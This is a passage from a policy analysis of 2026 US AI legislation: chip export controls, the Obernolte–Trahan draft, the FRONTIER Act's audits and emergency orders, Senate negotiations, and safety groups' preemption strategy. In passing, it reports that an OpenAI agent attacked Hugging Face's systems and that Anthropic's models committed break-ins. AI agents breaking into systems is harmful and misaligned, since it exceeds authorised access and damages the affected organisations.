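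The feared loss of Democratic support has not happened on this issue. Warren co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act, even though Banks promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "American first" measure, and she has backed all three 2026 bills. Chip controls may be unusual in this respect because the Biden administration had made them a Democratic policy too.

Many supporters of chip controls also held their security views long before Trump's return. Leicht accepts this, and advises organisations whose positions fit the Republican agenda to say so. A fair test of sincerity is whether a group wanted the same controls under Biden. Groups that did can also argue that export controls are among the few binding rules on computing power anywhere. Washington's framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary, whereas an exporter that ignores a licence requirement breaks the law. But export controls only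 limit what foreign customers can buy, so an American developer can still train whatever it likes at home.

### Whether the frame makes agreement with China harder

If a catastrophe could start in either the United States or China, slowing China is at best a partial answer. Some advocates want the two governments to agree on limits, but Leicht lists less adversarial treaties with China among the ideas that do not fit the administration's agenda. An organisation that has spent a year calling China the main danger may also struggle to argue for such a treaty later.

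Chip controls have annoyed Beijing but have not stopped it from discussing AI with the United States. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains when news broke in July that the three bills would join the defence package. After a summit between the two governments in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Commerce issued its remote-access rule just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, and the two leaders still discussed AI.

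The controls therefore did not stop the talks, though the talks produced few concrete results. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Nobody can tell whether friendlier trade policy would have achieved more, since the two countries have many other reasons to distrust each other.

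The AI Overwatch Act could affect future talks more directly. Trump has treated chips as something he can offer, and in 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China. If Congress bans Blackwell sales for 18 months, he cannot offer those chips during the ban in return for, say, Chinese limits on large training runs. Any such limits would also need verification, which location and workload checks might eventually provide, but China would have little reason to trust an American register that Congress designed to catch Chinese buyers.

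## The federal bills of 2026: frontier rules traded for limits on state laws

Several federal bills of 2026 would put safety duties on American frontier developers, which export controls on chips do not. Most of these bills would, in return, preempt some state AI laws. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

### What each side would gain

A company that builds a frontier model usually sells it in every state and would rather follow one set of rules than many. President Trump also wanted a single set of rules, and declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026). Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state laws will still take a bipartisan compromise. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so the Democrats who supply the missing votes can ask for something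 in return.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks safety advocates would still gain significantly from the exchange, even though California, New York and Illinois had already passed frontier rules. No state agency has the Commerce Department's experience of writing detailed technical regulations, and without such regulations a company can comply while revealing very little. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, meets California's requirement to publish a safety framework with a short, general document. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of lenient ones.

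Bullock also wants the federal government to build its expertise before an emergency. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the order, Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and that Anthropic had no due process.

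But the bargain would stop states from trying anything stronger. So far, every American law that puts binding safety duties on frontier developers has come from a state. Bullock expects states to pass tougher laws over the next few years, as the risks become harder to deny.

### Preemption in exchange for something else

Industry lobbyists also explored a trade without frontier rules. AI Today's *Big Tech’s desperate last push at AI regulation*, a short summary of a June 2026 report in The Verge, describes their attempt to tie a national AI law to the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill is aimed mainly at social media, and the Senate passed a version of it 91–3 in 2024. The White House was offering Congress a similar exchange at about the same time, but had not coordinated with House Republicans, who had their own version of the children's bill. The lobbyists therefore risked winning over the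 supporters of one version and losing those of the other.

This trade could be worse for frontier safety than ordinary displacement, in which a state legislature passes a narrow children's law and drops the frontier clauses but leaves existing frontier rules in place. A federal children's law with broad preemption could also cancel the core safety provisions that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Industry would have reason to offer this trade, because child-safety groups were among the most effective opponents of the 2025 moratorium and might drop their opposition if they got the law they wanted.

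Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat that moratorium, tried to satisfy many groups with one bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists it among the broader proposals for a national framework. Blackburn presented it as a way to protect children, creators, conservatives and local communities while replacing conflicting state laws with one set of rules. A bill this broad gives nearly everyone something to support and something to object to. A Democrat who wanted its protections for children would also have had to accept measures to counter alleged bias against conservatives.

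### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that only a policy written by both parties could last, and that people's protections should not depend on where they live.

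The draft included versions of four of the five core safety provisions. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and, within a year of enactment, hire a licensed outside auditor. The auditor would check every six months whether the company was complying and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

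These audits would be more frequent than Illinois's and wider in scope. The auditors would judge a company's framework as well as whether the company follows it, so they would not have to pass a company that follows a poor one. But Bullock could not find a clear penalty for a developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the advice. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft also gave nobody the power to stop a release.

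The whistleblower section protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock thinks this added little, because state laws already protect such reports and a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. He prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill by Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley that would cover reports of substantial dangers even when the conduct was legal. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both the whistleblower section and the weak enforcement of audits.

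Much of the draft had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, estimate AI's share of the job losses and describe any retraining they had offered. This goes well beyond the disclosure that Connecticut requires. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the draft also included text from bipartisan bills on fraud, cybersecurity, education and data centres' energy use. The draft therefore joined frontier rules to other political concerns, as well as trading them for preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions opposed it anyway. They evidently thought a layoff notice was not enough in return for accepting preemption.

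### Which state laws would have stopped

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on how companies offer or use a model after release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained that the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws and let state attorneys general help enforce the federal version. Her office also expected the draft to preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content.

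Bullock thought courts would read the clause more broadly. When Congress has reserved a subject for itself, judges have often looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which was a federal matter. A chatbot law that a company can obey only by retraining its model might fail for the same reason.

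On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have suspended a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have suspended several states' laws on chatbots and children. DLA Piper instead expected laws on companion chatbots to remain unaffected, because they deal with products already on the market. But a group that had spent years getting a state law passed would not want to leave that question to a court.

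Bullock thought that most AI safety groups, and others such as child-safety advocates, would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. He also thought it made no political sense to preempt popular child-safety laws with a bill that contained no child-safety provisions. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that enacting it as written would do more harm than good.

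The three-year limit made the exchange less risky for states, though perhaps not by much. The draft would have blocked new state laws on AI development in the years when Bullock expected them to matter most. Companies would also have had three years to get used to a single national standard and would surely have lobbied Congress to extend it.

### Why safety groups refused the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Bullock reports that the Democrats' House commission on AI complained that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The draft's six backers therefore had trouble with both the parties they hoped to bring together.

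Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that it did too little to justify preempting state laws, and that states had done far more on issues like child safety.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further and, in the week of the release, launched an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that existing state laws are a floor legislators can build on, and that the draft would make them a ceiling while the technology was still changing quickly. He added that states had protected families for two decades while Congress failed to act on technology.

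In *The Flood*, Leicht criticises the campaign for leaving out the draft's safety merits. He writes that the advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and that one closed with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, considers its safety gains unmistakably real but accepts that a safety group could reasonably have rejected it.

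This silence is partly excusable because ARI began the campaign before the sponsors had published their text, so its first advertisements could hardly have weighed the details of the audit section. But Congress had been expecting the proposal for some time, and people knew it would deal with preemption. The advertisements also used linkage in an unexpected way, since ARI works on frontier safety but drew on the public's horror at children's deaths to fight a bill that would have required frontier audits.

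Leicht thinks the coalition refused because it believes that state laws and growing public concern will keep improving the terms Congress offers, and that an early deal would prevent a better one. The reasons Carson gave on the day of the release were about the value of state laws, though they imply that he would have preferred a federal floor.

The coalition that formed to defeat the 2025 moratorium also has to stay together. It includes child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for narrow frontier rules. Leicht had earlier warned that such partners would let frontier clauses be dropped from a popular bill. In June 2026 the frontier groups instead gave up a federal audit requirement by rejecting a deal their partners would not have accepted. They had their own reasons to refuse, so loyalty may not have been decisive, but the alliance left them less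 room to negotiate.

Leicht worries mainly about the effect on other politicians. A legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition on privacy or copyright may conclude that an unusual proposal will bring hostile advertising. Leicht doubts the campaign killed the draft, though, because he thinks it was never going to pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It left out the layoff notices, education programmes and anti-fraud measures. The new bill covered only frontier models and was stronger than the June draft in several ways.

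The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size, measured over three years.

| Company | Threshold over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a safety framework, an annual outside audit and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
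| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, with reports at least every six months |

A company would have to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large, so one that had spent billions but had little revenue would be exempt from the framework and audit duties. The most thorough assessments would apply only to the very largest developers, whereas the June draft required them from any frontier developer with $500 million in annual revenue. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to cover dangerous models if researchers learned to train them with less computing power.

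The licensed organisations would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which under the bill means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is surprisingly flexible, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that a sizeable risk of disaster is acceptable. The assessor would then have to compare two very uncertain quantities.

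A developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets no specific fine for ignoring the recommendations, but it requires officials to write rules on when developers must take corrective action. That partly answers Bullock's objection to the June draft. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

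### A federal power to stop a model

That referral could lead to the most important addition of all, the emergency order. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend or restrict its development, its release or the company's own use of it. The process would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
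2. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding each time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it specified otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs.

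This is the fifth core safety provision, and none of the enacted state frontier laws contains it. A developer could release a model without permission unless the secretary intervened, so it is not a licensing system. It relies on one official's judgement, and Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

The bill would also give developers some protection. It makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the Fable order on that ground, officials would have to make findings and offer a hearing. A company that had watched Anthropic lose access to its customers overnight might well prefer a strong power bound by these rules to another improvised order.

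In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and incident reports to government. These limits are much narrower than the June draft's ban on regulating "development". The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, along with consumer protection and civil rights laws on the use of AI. But the preemption would be permanent, because the bill drops the three-year limit.

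The bill has no whistleblower section, and its list of preempted subjects does not include retaliation against employees, so the protections in California, Connecticut and Illinois would probably survive. The effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The bill would stop states from enforcing a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations", and lawyers could dispute whether a duty that California adopted in 2025 is new.

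### From September to November

Trahan and nine other House members wrote to House leaders on 16 September, after an OpenAI agent had attacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They called that summer's incidents "warning shots" and asked for urgent action on bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Her office reported that independent AI safety organisations and industry groups had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, so at least some safety organisations were willing to accept preemption of state laws once the sponsors had narrowed it.

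Senators were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The negotiators were the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

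Cruz was negotiating over such a power only a year after he had tried to pause state AI laws without offering any frontier rules in return. A duty of care would also revive an idea that California and New York had abandoned, that companies should have to act on a risk as well as describe it. But the senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

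Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A final bill limited to those risks would not cover the hacking that had made Congress pay attention. He had also cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Child safety therefore took up time that the frontier bill needed, even though nobody had linked the two.

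In October the top Democrat on Cruz's committee released her own framework on catastrophic risk, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A November revision of the FRONTIER Act and the outline of a proposed SAFE AI Act both went further towards Carson's position, because both would keep stronger state laws in force and make federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

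### Whether the later versions were stronger

The table compares the June draft, the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the Senate draft as Reuters described it.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of violations of federal AI law | None | Not reported |
| Safety framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Not reported; a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
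| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Not reported |
| Third-party audit | Every six months for large developers | Annual for large developers; also an assessment at least every six months for the largest | Tests under discussion |
| Power to order corrections or block a release | None | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Power to block certain releases |
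| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | State AI laws; exact scope not reported |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No limit | Not reported |

The duties on developers became stronger in most respects between June and July. The new emergency power matters more than the shorter reporting deadline, and the preemption clause is now less of a threat to everyone outside frontier policy. The July text dropped the section on whistleblower protection, though that section was weak. Whether July's permanent preemption of three subjects is better than June's temporary preemption of a large, vague category depends on what states would otherwise do. An advocate who expects Illinois or California to require much tougher audits by 2030 has good reason to prefer the June time limit.

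The November revision again improves the terms for safety groups, but it also weakens the bargain. If a state can still require more than federal law does, a developer gains much less from a national standard. Republicans who wanted to end the patchwork of state laws would be voting for federal regulation while keeping much of the patchwork. The frontier rules would then have to pass on their merits or with support from developers that had come to want federal rules for other reasons. OpenAI's request in September for mandatory safety rules makes such support more plausible than it was in June, but OpenAI also wanted a national standard.

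### Did refusing the June deal pay off?

By December, the groups that turned down the June draft had seen better proposals, but none had become law. If a later deal is twice as valuable as the one refused, waiting is the better choice as long as the later deal is more than half as likely to pass as the first. This comparison leaves out the harm from delay and the benefit of keeping state laws in the meantime. If Leicht is right that the June draft had almost no chance of passing, waiting made sense even if a better deal was unlikely.

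The June draft would have limited valuable state laws. If Congress had passed it quickly, Illinois and New York would have been unable to enforce their frontier rules for three years. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law a month after the draft appeared, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's requirement for audits of children's chatbots, which became law in September, would have faced at least a legal challenge wherever it affected how companies train their models.

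It is much harder to show that refusal produced the better terms. Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft to hear objections, and Trahan's office was open to changes in the whistleblower and audit sections. A polite letter might have won some of the same changes as the advertisements. The Fable order in June had also given Congress a new reason to write proper rules for stopping a model. Anthropic first disclosed break-ins by its models on 30 July, a week after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, so that disclosure cannot explain the bill's text. The July bill does closely match the objections to preemption, since its sponsors narrowed the clause that critics disliked most and exempted child-safety laws. Opposition probably contributed to those changes, though the campaign's tone may not have.

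The summer's incidents fit the coalition's bet that concern about AI would grow, and they seem to have improved the terms on offer in the Senate, but ARI could not have planned on them. A group that refuses a deal because it expects more warning shots also accepts the risk that one of them will be a catastrophe, while there is still no federal audit or emergency power in place. Bullock's argument about expertise is another reason not to wait, since an agency created in the summer would already be hiring staff and writing its rules.

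Elections have helped the coalition less than the incidents did. Voters in the November midterms had many other things to decide, so the results are poor evidence on preemption. The closest test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First, a political network connected to ARI, backed Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Leicht puts the spending at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. Leicht thinks such fights are frightening candidates away from AI policy, and that congressional leaders are encouraging members not to take a position. If so, rising public concern may not turn into votes for a stronger bill.

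The midterms do set a deadline, because any bill the current Congress has not passed will expire when the new one meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has demanded a single national standard. Those conditions favour a bill like the July one over the November revision, unless another incident changes what Republicans and developers are willing to accept.
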